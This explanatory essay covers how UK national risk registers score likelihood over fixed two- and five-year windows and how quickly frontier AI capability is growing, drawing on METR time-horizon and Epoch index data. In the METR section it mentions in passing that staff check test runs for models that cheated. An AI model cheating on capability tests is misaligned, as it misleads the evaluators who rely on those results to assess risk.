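# Fixed time horizons in national risk assessments and the pace of AI progress

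## How governments assess national risks

A national risk assessment is a government's list of the disasters that could strike the country, with an estimate of how likely each one is and how much harm it would do. Governments use these lists to decide which disasters to plan, stockpile and rehearse for. Each estimate of likelihood covers a set period, called the assessment window, such as the next year or the next five years.

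Most entries on such lists concern hazards that change slowly, or at least in familiar ways. Artificial intelligence (AI) is harder to fit into these lists. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, so the systems it covers change from year to year. Transformative AI means AI that changes society on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Whether an assessment with a window of two to five years can adequately cover either depends on how officials produce their numbers. The United Kingdom has published an unusual amount about how its officials do this.

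The Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of the UK government, maintains a classified National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA) and a public version of it, the National Risk Register (NRR). The current edition contains 87 standalone risks and eight linked scenarios, according to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). One of the risks, severe space weather, is a useful example of the process because auditors have followed it through the system.

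### From owner to scenario

Space weather is the effect on Earth of eruptions and radiation from the Sun. Most of it passes unnoticed, but a large enough storm can disrupt satellites, aviation and electricity networks.

The Cabinet Office assigns each risk to a lead government department, normally the one that deals with the subject day to day. The energy department leads on a national power cut, for example, according to the UK government's (2025) update on its response to the Covid-19 Inquiry. But the National Audit Office's *The UK's resilience to severe space weather* (2026), a report by Parliament's spending watchdog, lists four public bodies that share responsibility for space weather. The Met Office, the national weather service, identifies and assesses the risk. The science department coordinates the government's work, a role it formally took over from the energy department in December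 2025. The auditors found some confusion about which department was responsible for what.

A risk must also meet a threshold to be listed. In an older internal guide from the UK government (2024), now among the Covid-19 Inquiry's published evidence, the threshold was at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of the event in the next year. An attack could instead qualify if there was credible evidence that someone had the intent and the capability, and that the country was vulnerable. Officials put risks that did not qualify "under review". Possible reasons were that the harm was too small, that a more likely risk had much the same consequences, or that there was not enough evidence to assess the risk. Lack of evidence is a particular problem for new technologies, because even a large risk may stay off the list if it has no track record and nobody can yet score it.

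The owner then writes a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible form of the risk, excluding highly unlikely variations. For space weather, the Met Office describes one to two weeks of extreme solar activity, with several kinds of eruption and at least one storm about as strong as the Carrington event of 1859, the largest on record. The Met Office draws on a standing group of specialists. *Summary of space weather worst-case environments* (Hapgood and Horne, 2026), written for that group, sets out a reasonable worst case for the physical conditions that threaten power grids, satellite navigation, aircraft and other systems. All later scores refer to this scenario and don't directly measure the risk from milder or worse storms.

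### What the likelihood score means

The owner then estimates the percentage chance that the scenario will occur at least once within the assessment window. The window is five years for non-malicious risks, such as accidents and natural hazards, and two years for malicious ones, such as terrorism and cyber attacks. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2025 edition* (2025) converts the percentage into a score from 1 to 5 and lists the scores alongside the standard terms British intelligence analysts use for likelihood.

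| Score | Chance of at least one occurrence in the window | Analysts' wording |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | Remote chance |
| 2 | 0.2 to 1% | Remote chance |
| 3 | 1 to 5% | Remote chance |
| 4 | 5 to 25% | Highly unlikely |
| 5 | Over 25% | Anything from "unlikely" to "almost certain" |

Each step up the scale represents a roughly fivefold increase in likelihood, so the scale distinguishes much less finely between common events than between rare ones. For example, a risk whose likelihood rose from 30% to 90% would keep its score of 5. Officials justify this on the grounds that every risk in the NSRA is relatively unlikely. That is reasonable for volcanic eruptions and dam failures, but the scale is poorly suited to an event that officials come to expect.

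In 2025 the government put severe space weather at 5 to 25% over five years, a score of 4. Because the figure refers to at least one occurrence, it depends on the length of the window. If the chance in any one year is *p*, and the years are independent of each other, the chance of at least one occurrence in *n* years is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

A 5 to 25% chance of the storm over five years corresponds to about 1.0 to 5.6% in a single year. Over two years the chance would be roughly 2 to 11%, which covers parts of scores 3 and 4, even though both calculations assume the same solar activity.

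The official figure is higher than the historical record alone would suggest. If the Carrington event was the only direct hit of its size in the 166 years to 2025, the chance of another is about 3% over five years, which gives a score of 3. A storm of similar size that missed Earth in July 2012 is one reason for a higher estimate, but the record is so short that assessors have to rely on modelling and judgement.

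The formula also assumes that the annual chance stays the same. Suppose instead that a risk has a 0.5% chance of occurring in the first year, and that this chance doubles every year. Over five years, the chance of at least one occurrence is about 15%, and more than half of it comes from the fifth year. An owner who held the first year's rate constant would get 2.5%, and a score one band too low. The UK method allows owners to model a rising trend, but they have to know that the trend exists. The final score also does not show whether the risk is concentrated at the start of the window or at its end, and an event expected in the month after the window closes adds nothing to the score.

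### Accidents and attacks

Owners of non-malicious risks estimate likelihood from data, modelling and expert analysis. These methods work best when there are past events to count or a physical process to simulate.

Attacks require a different method because an attacker chooses the time and the target. According to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, assessors weigh malicious actors' intent to carry out the attack, their capability to do so, and the vulnerability of the likely targets. They combine these judgements into a single percentage, using the analysts' vocabulary as a guide. An attack on the power grid by a group that has the intent but lacks the skill would be rated unlikely. If a new tool gave the group that skill, the likelihood should rise even if intent and vulnerability stayed the same. This is one way progress in AI can affect the assessment of a risk that is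 not itself about AI.

The Cabinet Office puts malicious and non-malicious risks on one scale so that planners can compare them, but risks with the same score can have different annual likelihoods because they are assessed over different periods. A storm with a 10% chance over five years and a cyber attack with a 10% chance over two years both score 4, but at constant rates the attack is about two and a half times as likely in any given year.

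### Impact, expert challenge and the matrix

Owners score harm separately, from 0 to 5 on each of seven dimensions, which include human welfare, essential services, the economy and international relations. These scores are combined into an overall score from 1 to 5. For deaths, a 1 means up to eight and a 5 means more than 1,000. For economic cost, a 1 means millions of pounds and a 5 means tens of billions. The top score also has no upper limit, so an event that killed 2,000 people would receive the same score for deaths as one that killed 200,000.

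In 2022 the Met Office estimated that a solar storm as severe as the Carrington event would cost the UK about £9 billion, which would score 4 on the economic measure. The National Audit Office regards that figure as uncertain. Planners understand the effects of a local power cut fairly well, but they know much less about the effects of computer chip errors or intermittent satellite navigation signals.

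Panels of experts from industry, universities, charities and government then challenge the draft. They look for inconsistent scores, add evidence and point out uncertainties. An independent chair now leads each panel, according to *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), the Cabinet Office's progress report on the plan of the same name. The department responsible for the risk still writes the scenario and the first scores, so the experts mostly react to the department's framing.

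The result is a dot on a grid of likelihood against impact. In the 2025 register, severe space weather scores 4 on both. Lines on either side of a dot show how confident the assessors are. For some sensitive subjects, the public grid shows only the average of several classified scenarios, so a single dot can represent scenarios that differ widely in likelihood or impact.

Under the older internal guide, risks in the red corner of the grid were likely to need their own plans, while generic plans for common consequences, such as mass casualties or the loss of electricity, could cover the rest. Planners may come to treat a risk's scenario as a forecast, which the National Audit Office notes that past reviews of the NSRA warned against. The government is now reviewing the method, partly to consider several scenarios for each risk, and expects to make changes from 2027.

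### Acute and chronic risks

Everything described so far applies to acute risks, which are discrete events that may need an emergency response. A chronic risk is a continuing challenge that gradually weakens the economy, society or security. The UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* points out that chronic risks both cause harm themselves and make acute events more likely or more serious, as climate change does with severe weather.

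The UK government used to assess acute and chronic risks together in the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA). Under older guidance, risk owners were to write the scenario for a chronic risk as an increase or decrease over a specified period. The government removed chronic risks from the NSRA in 2022 and later built a separate process for them. It reasoned that scoring by probability works less well for systemic, enduring problems. The new process instead uses futures and systems thinking to explore how trends might develop and affect one another.

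AI is on the chronic list. It also enters the acute register indirectly, because the owner of each acute risk must now give evidence of how chronic risks such as AI interact with that risk and make it worse. The 2026 guide gives the example of cyber attacks, since AI can automate them and lower the skill they require. Transformative AI fits neither category well, because it might arrive as a trend without any single emergency but move much faster than "chronic" suggests.

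### Four periods that are easy to confuse

The assessment window is one of several periods that determine whether an assessment is useful. Suppose a homeowner asks a surveyor whether the roof will leak within the next five years. Those five years are the assessment window. The homeowner orders a new survey every two years, which is the revision cycle. The report arrives six weeks after the surveyor's visit. This delay is the production lag, and a gale in the fifth week can loosen tiles that the report describes as sound. If the homeowner then decides on a new roof, the builders need four months to finish it, which is the lead time.

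Shortening one period does not shorten the others. A homeowner with monthly surveys would still wait four months for the roof.

The UK assesses risks over a window of two or five years. According to the Cabinet Office's *About the National Risk Register*, one full classified assessment was completed in autumn 2022. The public register drawn from it appeared in August 2023, so the production lag for public readers was most of a year. Vigil, a European satellite intended to improve forecasts of when solar eruptions will reach Earth, is an example of lead time. The government has committed about £300 million to it, and the National Audit Office gives its expected launch date as 2031. The five-year window of the 2025 assessment will have closed by then, and the funding began before that assessment was made.

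The revision cycle has changed most. The UK government used to reassess the risks together for each new edition, but its *National Risk Register 2025* announced a "dynamic assessment process", in which officials update individual risks as evidence arrives. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *National Security Risk Assessment Methodology Review*, which the Cabinet Office commissioned in 2021, had recommended that the timing of each risk's review depend on how sensitive the risk is to technological and social change, rather than follow a standard interval.

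### Windows and revision cycles compared

Other official assessments combine the two periods differently. The UK Health Security Agency's *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2026) uses much of the NRR's method to assess 22 health risks. The U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) reports every year on threats to national security under a law passed for the 2021 financial year. In the European Union, Decision No 1313/2013/EU on civil protection requires member states to send the European Commission a summary of their own risk assessments.

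| Assessment | Published by | Assessment window | Revision cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSRA and NRR, non-malicious risks | UK government | 5 years | Rolling; the last two public editions came 18 months apart |
| NSRA and NRR, malicious risks | UK government | 2 years | As above |
| Health Security Risk Assessment | UK Health Security Agency | 5 years | First edition June 2026; more to follow |
| Annual Threat Assessment | U.S. Intelligence Community | Mainly the next year | Every year |
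| Summaries for the European Commission | EU member states | Left to each state | Every 3 years |

In the American case, the window and the cycle are about the same length, so each report's window ends roughly when its successor appears. The latest public British edition, the UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), came out on 14 July 2026. Its five-year window is more than three times as long as the gap between it and the previous public edition. Successive British editions therefore estimate the chance of an event over largely the same years, and a later edition can correct an earlier one well before the earlier one's window closes.

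## Why most assessments look two to five years ahead

Since 2022, the UK has assessed accidents and natural hazards over the next five years and attacks over the next two. In the twelve years before that, officials used periods ranging from one year to twenty. Those earlier choices seem to have depended more on who would use the assessment than on how fast the risks were changing.

### From twenty years to two

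The UK government introduced the NSRA in 2010 to rank threats to national security. According to the government's *Fact Sheet 2*, officials extended the method of the existing, classified National Risk Assessment to cover the next twenty years and events overseas. Ministers on the National Security Council then sorted the most important risks into three tiers. The top tier held the highest priorities for the next five years: terrorism, cyber attacks, an international military crisis, and a major accident or natural hazard such as an influenza pandemic. In 2015, the government again combined a long outlook with a short list of priorities for action.

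The five-year figure matched the government's own timetable, as the results fed into a defence and security review that ministers planned to repeat every five years. David Blagden, a security scholar at the University of Exeter, explains in *The flawed promise of national security risk assessment* (2018) that the purpose was to rank risks for the coming cycle. He considers it useful to weigh severity against likelihood, but concludes that the exercise will remain flawed until the government deals with nine limitations. Changing the window would not fix all of them. When a House of Lords committee asked him which were the most critical, he first said that officials write such lists for public purposes.

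In the 2017 public register, officials scored the likelihood of pandemics over five years, according to the House of Lords committee's report *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021). By the 2019 edition, they had merged the two classified assessments into one and adopted a two-year window. Roger Hargreaves, who ran the Cabinet Office unit in charge of the process, explained the merger to the same committee in evidence published as the House of Lords' *Risk Assessment and Risk Planning* (2020). He said that local planners have to prepare for both floods and terrorist attacks, and that two registers with different methods made the risks hard to compare. He thought that short periods suited attacks, that longer ones mattered more for hazards, and that two years was the right balance.

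The phrase "two-year window" is slightly misleading for that edition. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience*, which followed from its review of the 2019 method, explains that officials used the two years to decide which risks to include, then scored the chance of each scenario occurring within the next year. The Lords committee described the scores as two-year likelihoods, but the likelihood axis in the 2020 public register, which the Academy reprinted, refers to "the next year". If a committee that had seen a version of the classified document misread the period, other readers probably did too.

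### The official case for a short window

Hargreaves gave the fullest public defence of the two-year window in his evidence. He argued that officials can describe a risk more specifically over a short period, because they are less sure how it will develop over a longer one. The assessment was meant to help people plan for emergencies, and he said officials were not trying to predict the future. A planner who has to decide how many ambulances or generators to provide needs a fairly definite scenario.

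This argument is strongest for attacks, where officials depend more on intelligence than on historical records. Hargreaves pointed out that past behaviour is a poor guide to what an attacker will intend in future. A hostile group can change its aims or its leaders within months, so officials may have very little evidence about what it will intend in four or five years.

He also argued that planners rarely need more notice, because two years, one year or even some months would be enough to improve the response significantly in the overwhelming majority of emergencies. If he is right, a planner loses little by waiting until a risk becomes likely within the window.

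Lord Rees, a committee member who had co-founded a Cambridge centre that studies extreme risks, gave a counterexample from the pandemic then under way. Protective clothing can be stored for ten years or more, so a government might reasonably stockpile it even if the chance of a pandemic were below 5% a year. At a constant 5% a year, the chance of at least one pandemic is about 10% over two years but 64% over twenty, and the twenty-year figure is more relevant when buying equipment that lasts that long.

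Hargreaves replied that organisations were free to plan further ahead and that his unit gave them information about longer-term trends. Public bodies already held stockpiles of flood equipment for this reason. His answer is fair for flooding, which has a long record and established organisations to deal with it. It is weaker for a new risk, because it may be nobody's job to plan beyond the official window.

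Officials also divided the work between emergency planning and ordinary policy. They treated climate change and antimicrobial resistance as long-term policy problems, with their own assessments and action plans, and used the NSRA for the emergencies they might cause. Hargreaves accepted that the government could have drawn the line elsewhere. The division suits a trend that takes decades but is less suitable for one that could go from policy question to emergency within a few years, because emergency planners and policy officials may each expect the other to deal with it.

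Another committee member asked how the process handled risks without a recent precedent, such as AI. Hargreaves said officials used trends, horizon scanning and academic advice as well as historical data. But he conceded that there was probably a tendency to think about what had happened before.

Budgeting is another practical reason for short windows. Governments usually set departmental budgets for a few years at a time, and the ministers who pay for a precaution may have left office before anyone needs it. Hargreaves said that flood defences offered an excellent return and that there were far more projects available than the budget could cover, yet there was still a debate every year about how much to spend. The Lords committee accused the Treasury and spending departments of discouraging long-term preventive spending. Short budget cycles help explain why a government might not act on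 a twenty-year estimate, but they are a poor reason not to make one.

### What the two reviews recommended

The Lords committee rejected a single two-year window for all risks, saying it would lead to inaccurate assessments. Sir Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, had told its members, "If you take a two-year outlook, you get the wrong answer." Lord Harris, who chaired the National Preparedness Commission, thought even a focus on the next two to five years missed long-term issues.

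Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, raised the problem of a risk's "velocity", meaning how fast it can go from unlikely to likely. Velocity is a reason to look further ahead and to revise assessments more often. Airmic, an association of insurance and risk managers, wanted more frequent updates so that businesses would not measure themselves against an outdated register. Others wanted a "live" document that officials would revise continually. Gideon Henderson, the environment department's chief scientific adviser, agreed that officials should inspect risks continuously but wanted to keep a regular deadline, because deadlines force people to act.

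The committee recommended changes to both the window and the revision cycle. The UK government accepted some of them in its March 2022 reply, *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks*.

| The committee's recommendation | The government's reply |
|---|---|
| Use a five-year window | Up to five years where appropriate, but not for all risks, and particularly not for malicious ones |
| Reassess every risk each year | Update risks continuously, according to need |
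| Reassess fast-changing risks more often | No separate commitment, but continuous updates could achieve this |
| Add a 15-year assessment for chronic risks, low-likelihood risks, risks with unpredictable timing and the most significant risks | A separate method for chronic risks, with no commitment to 15 years |

The reply to the last recommendation left a gap, because a separate process for chronic risks does not cover rare but sudden events, such as an extreme solar storm. The committee also wanted officials to consider such events over 15 years, but the public register still gives no likelihood for them beyond five years.

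The Royal Academy of Engineering consulted more than 130 people who used or contributed to the NSRA, but did not recommend a particular number of years. It warned that a short window limits the use of foresight methods and may leave too little time to build major defences, while a very long one can make it unclear who is responsible for acting.

The Academy instead wanted officials to rely less on likelihood. Its most radical proposal was to replace the likelihood axis with a measure of the country's preparedness, so that the most urgent risks would be those with high impact and low preparedness. It tried the idea on a flooding scenario with participants including staff from the environment department and the Environment Agency. The length of the window would matter much less under this system, because officials can judge whether hospitals have enough beds for a disaster without estimating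 when it will happen.

But the Academy thought likelihood would remain relevant where the country cannot expand its response quickly. These risks have long lead times, and a two-year estimate is least useful for them. Hargreaves's defence therefore holds for emergencies that planners can prepare for in months, but not for those that need many years of preparation. The government would need to know each risk's lead time before it could choose a sensible window.

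Covid-19 shows the limits of a longer window. In the 2017 register, officials gave both pandemic influenza and emerging infectious diseases a likelihood score of 4 out of 5 over five years. But in their scenario for a new infectious disease other than influenza, several thousand people developed symptoms and up to 100 died. By November 2021, the UK had recorded 166,730 deaths with Covid-19 listed as a cause. A government exercise in 2016 had found that the country could not cope with the extreme demands of a severe influenza pandemic, and one participant told the committee that there was a "lack of will" to apply the lessons. The window was long enough, but the scenario was far too mild and the government did not act on the warnings it had.

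### Why the windows split in 2022

The UK government explained the change in its *National Risk Register* (2023), saying that officials could assess non-malicious risks "with confidence" over a longer period. It had told the Lords committee that uncertainty became unacceptably high beyond two years for most malicious risks. The government kept both windows in 2026, reasoning that malicious threats can change much more quickly than non-malicious ones.

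For natural hazards, the change restored a period that officials had already used in 2017. The case for keeping the two-year period for attacks is weaker than it sounds. The Lords committee found that estimates of likelihood could be uncertain by a factor of ten or more, especially for malicious risks, which covers at least two bands on a scale with fivefold steps. Officials already accept that much uncertainty in two-year estimates, so they could publish a five-year estimate with a wider margin of error. Planners would then at least know whether officials expected the threat to grow.

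Rapid change can also be a reason to look further ahead. In the House of Lords' *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate* (2023), Lord Rees said that a two-year likelihood was not enough for threats that may be rising every year, such as engineered pandemics and massive cyber attacks. Continuous updates would let officials notice the rise sooner, but would still give planners no estimate for anything more than two years away. A two-year estimate is adequate for training hospital staff to work without computers, but much less so for replacing the computers in every hospital.

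In its *Response to the National Risk Register 2023* (2023), the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank that works on extreme risks, supported the 2022 move to five years for non-malicious risks but asked for an assessment of chronic risks, including extreme ones, over 15 to 25 years. It also asked how officials would keep the public register as up to date as the classified assessment, which they had begun to review continually.

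CLTR objected that the 2023 register left AI out of its acute risks, even though the government had acknowledged that AI risks were both chronic and acute. CLTR suggested that AI could make accidents, cyber attacks and disinformation worse. These risks don't all have the same assessment window. A power cut that an AI system caused by mistake would count as an accident and be assessed over five years, while an attack on the grid using the same system would be assessed over two.

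### How unequal windows affect the scores

Because the windows differ, two risks that are equally likely in any given year can receive different scores.

Suppose an accident and an attack each have a constant 3% chance of happening in any year. The chance of at least one accident over five years is 14.1%, and the chance of at least one attack over two years is 5.9%. Both figures fall between 5% and 25%, so officials would give both risks the same score, 4.

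At 2% a year, however, the accident has a 9.6% chance over five years and scores 4, while the attack has a 4.0% chance over two years and scores 3. The table converts the boundaries between scores into annual chances, assuming the chance is the same every year.

| Score | Annual chance needed, five-year window | Annual chance needed, two-year window |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.04% | 0.10% |
| 3 | 0.20% | 0.50% |
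| 4 | 1.02% | 2.53% |
| 5 | 5.59% | 13.40% |

The scores differ whenever the annual chance lies between the two figures in any row of the table. For example, an annual chance of 0.3% scores 3 over five years and 2 over two years, while 0.7% scores 3 over both periods. If the annual chance is constant, the scores never differ by more than one point, and any difference makes the attack look less likely than the accident. If annual chances were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, with as many risks between 0.1% and 1% as between 1% and 10%, a little over half would fall in the ranges where the scores differ.

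This matters when planners compare two causes of the same disruption. The 2026 register includes new entries for a cyber attack on data infrastructure and for disruption to data infrastructure. If both had the same 2% annual chance, the disruption entry would still score one point higher on likelihood. Before the two types of risk had separate time windows, Vallance warned the Lords committee that calculating malicious and non-malicious likelihoods differently could skew planning and funding.

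The distortion is smaller than the tenfold uncertainty in some of the underlying estimates. But it always goes in the same direction, unlike errors of judgement, which can go either way. Officials could also easily correct it by publishing an annual probability next to each score.

The change of window also makes it harder to compare editions. The 2020 and 2023 registers used the same percentage bands, but the 2020 one applied them to the likelihood over the next year rather than the next five. A hazard with a constant 3% annual chance would have scored 3 in 2020 and 4 in 2023. The longer window adds one point to almost every hazard's score. The main exceptions are hazards that already scored 5 and those with an annual chance below 0.04%. A one-point rise between the two editions is therefore not, on its own, evidence that a hazard had become more likely.

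The gap between the two windows can be much wider if the annual chance is rising. If an attack has a 1% chance in the first year and that chance doubles every year, it reaches 16% in the fifth. The chance of at least one attack is about 3% over two years, which scores 3, and about 28% over five years, which scores 5. The shorter window leaves out most of the increase, and officials use it for attacks, the category they expect to change fastest.

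## How much AI capability changes within one assessment window

A risk whose annual chance doubles every year is already hard to score over a fixed window. Frontier AI has been improving faster than that, doubling more than three times a year on the best-known measure of AI ability. The measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and mostly covers software work. Officials can't derive a likelihood score from it, but they can use it to estimate how much the technology may change over a two-year or five-year window.

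### How METR builds its measure

A model's task time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* bases its estimates on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity whose results a computer can check. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of these tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. Where it has no reliable human time, it uses expert estimates or times from quality testing.

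The professionals have about five years' experience on average, but they start each task without knowing the project, as a new contractor would. A "two-hour task" is therefore one that takes a capable newcomer two hours, and someone who already knew the project would often finish it sooner.

METR then gives a model the tools it needs, such as the ability to run code, and has it attempt each task six times. Staff look for runs in which the model cheated, and the whole exercise takes at least one or two weeks. Finally they fit a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task. One way to write it is

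P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^β)

where *t* is the time a human needs, *h* is the task time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half.

The figure measures task length by how long people take, not how long the model works, and models usually finish several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model also doesn't have an even chance of success on every task of that length. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a task time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. An assessor interested in one technique may find that a model has either mastered it or can't do it at all.

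METR also publishes the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, which is considerably shorter. If β were 1, the 80% length would be a quarter of the 50% length. The 50% figure is too generous for some risks and too strict for others. A hospital that relied on an AI system would want a success rate far above 80%, while a criminal who can try a thousand companies might be content with 5%.

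### The November 2026 results

In March 2025, the best models had a task time horizon of about an hour. By November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) had reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people who had tried the same tasks.

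The 27-hour figure comes from a new, harder set of tasks, introduced because the old set had become too easy for models. METR (2026) had enlarged the old set in January from 170 tasks to 228, including 31 that take a person eight hours or more, up from 14. But by May it was warning that it could no longer reliably measure anything above 16 hours. Adding harder tasks takes a lot of specialist labor. Timing two people on each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours.

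Earlier estimates of the doubling time give a rough test of how well the trend predicts. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) put it at seven months for models released since 2019, possibly falling to four months in 2024. From a starting point of one hour in March 2025, the seven-month figure would have predicted about seven hours by November 2026, and the four-month figure would have predicted 32. METR found 27 hours, so the prediction from the long-run average was nearly four times too low, even though that average was based on more data.

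### Converting a doubling time into a window

If the doubling time stays constant, the growth over an assessment window is

growth factor = 2^(window ÷ doubling time)

with both periods in the same unit. Two years at a doubling time of 3.6 months contain 6.7 doublings, which multiply the task time horizon by about 100.

The table also includes an intermediate estimate from a LessWrong post. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at around 135 days for the first part of 2025, down from about 185 days in 2024.

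| Doubling time | Source of the estimate | Growth in 1 year | Growth in 2 years | Growth in 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | METR, early 2025 | 3-fold | 11-fold | 380-fold |
| 4.4 months | ryan_greenblatt, August 2025 | 6.5-fold | 43-fold | 12,000-fold |
| 3.6 months | METR, November 2026 | 10-fold | 100-fold | 100,000-fold |

The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of about nine over two years and more than 270 over five. Starting from 27 hours, the slower pace would lead in five years to tasks that take one person about five years of full-time work, and the faster pace to tasks that take 1,400 working years. Nobody could time a person on a task that long, so the 1,400-year figure doesn't correspond to anything METR could measure.

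METR published both estimates, less than two years apart. They differ so much over a five-year window that an official should not put much weight on either as a five-year forecast. The two-year figures are more usable because both imply that the systems available at the end of the window will handle much longer tasks than the ones available at the start.

Officials need a probability, though, and a probability can't exceed 100%, so some of the disagreement is harmless. The next table applies METR's curve to two imaginary projects, one needing 200 hours of skilled work and the other 20,000 hours, or about ten working years. The calculation sets β to 1 for simplicity and uses a starting horizon of 27 hours.

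| Chance that a model completes the project | 200 hours | 20,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 12% | 0.1% |
| In 2 years, 7-month doubling | 59% | 1.4% |
| In 2 years, 3.6-month doubling | 93% | 12% |
| In 5 years, 7-month doubling | 98% | 34% |
| In 5 years, 3.6-month doubling | Over 99% | 99% |

After five years, both doubling times give near certainty for the smaller project, but for the larger one the estimates range from about one in three to almost certain. Uncertainty about the pace therefore matters mainly for the largest projects, which an assessor of extreme risks would also worry about most. Real projects are messier than METR's tasks, so these percentages only illustrate the arithmetic.

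### Errors in the level and errors in the pace

METR could be wrong about how long a task a model can do today, or about how fast that length is growing. These two mistakes would affect the figures very differently.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on LessWrong, suggests that the first kind of mistake is more likely. It allows for uncertainty in the human times, which METR treats as exact. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts would raise them by 28 to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

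At the current pace, an error of 2.3 times in the level amounts to about four months of progress. A 10% error in the doubling time matters more over a long window, since it would put the five-year growth factor anywhere from about 36,000 to 375,000. The author also could not rule out that METR used stronger people to time its harder tasks, which would bias the estimated pace.

Equal multiples of task length also may not be equal steps in difficulty. William Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the results for 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. He found that tasks of two minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This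 casts more doubt on the long historical trend than on the recent one, because the recent growth, from one hour to 27 hours, is above the two-to-30-minute range.

Lewis (2026) argues more broadly in *General capability* that AI ability, unlike temperature, has no scale on which each extra unit means the same amount of improvement. Test scores and task lengths only measure things related to ability. If he is right, a model that can complete tasks 100 times as long is not necessarily 100 times as capable, let alone 100 times as risky. Officials can avoid this problem by asking which specific harmful tasks a model could complete at the end of the window.

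### Whether the pace will stay constant

The growth formula also holds only if the doubling time stays constant within the window. If it were seven months in the first year and 3.6 months in the second, the two-year growth would be about 33-fold, far from both the 11-fold and 100-fold estimates. Forecasters disagree about whether the doubling time is more likely to shorten or lengthen.

One reason to expect a slowdown is that companies can increase spending on a new training method only until it takes up much of their budget. *METR Time Horizons*, an article that followed METR's January 2026 update, estimated growth at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicted a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, accounted for a sizeable share of computing costs. The slowdown had not appeared by November,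 when METR's figures still corresponded to tenfold growth a year.

The case for acceleration is that AI now does some of the research that improves AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used internal data from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, and concluded that capabilities there had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's range of uncertainty as about 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot properly check the conclusion.

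In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) works backwards from the doubled pace of AI progress to estimate how much AI must be helping researchers. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Progress depends on better algorithms and on more computing power for training, and AI has mainly sped up the work on algorithms. To double the overall pace, algorithms would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Labour has to increase by more than that, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, the gain in labour has to be the square of the gain in algorithms, or four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so she puts the current gain in labour at around ten times.

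If AI keeps raising that figure, the doubling time could shorten within a single window. Cotra acknowledges that her estimate is very uncertain, and the same scarcity of easy ideas could slow progress again. Whether or not this process leads to transformative AI within a few years, it matters to risk assessors that the pace has recently changed by a factor of about two and could do so again before a five-year window closes.

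### A second measure, from Epoch AI

METR's tasks are mostly about software. The Epoch Capabilities Index is a broader measure that combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests. Epoch AI, the research group that produces the index, found in a September 2026 data insight that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Jaeho Lee put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. By 11 November 2026, the group's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, gave GPT-6 Astra's score as 169 and reported a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied that record within days. A five-point rise is about four months' progress at the earlier trend. The two scores for GPT-6 Astra differ by three points, or two to three months' progress, so small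 differences between models deserve little attention.

At 14 points a year, the best score would rise by 28 points over the UK's two-year window and 70 over its five-year one. These increases look much smaller than METR's because the scales differ, and a steady rise in index points can accompany exponential growth in the hours METR measures. The index also has no natural zero, so a score of 174 is not twice as good as 87. It is useful to an assessor because it also shows rapid progress since 2024, on a wider range of tests than METR's.

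An overall score can hide how a model performs on the ability that matters for a given risk. GPT-6 Astra scored higher than Fable 5.1 on the overall index and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but it scored 164 in software engineering, below Fable's 167. The software score would be more useful to the owner of a cyber risk.

Epoch AI also found acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically and companies can train models on the results. A fourth measure showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of data from before the newer "reasoning" models. The acceleration may therefore be weaker in work that is harder to check. In follow-up work on other fields, METR found similar exponential trends but very different task lengths, which suggests that officials should look for evidence specific to each risk.

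### Simulated company networks

The UK government has such evidence for cyber attacks. Its AI Security Institute builds simulated company networks and tests whether frontier models can break into them without human help. These tests resemble an entry in the National Risk Register much more closely than a list of programming tasks does.

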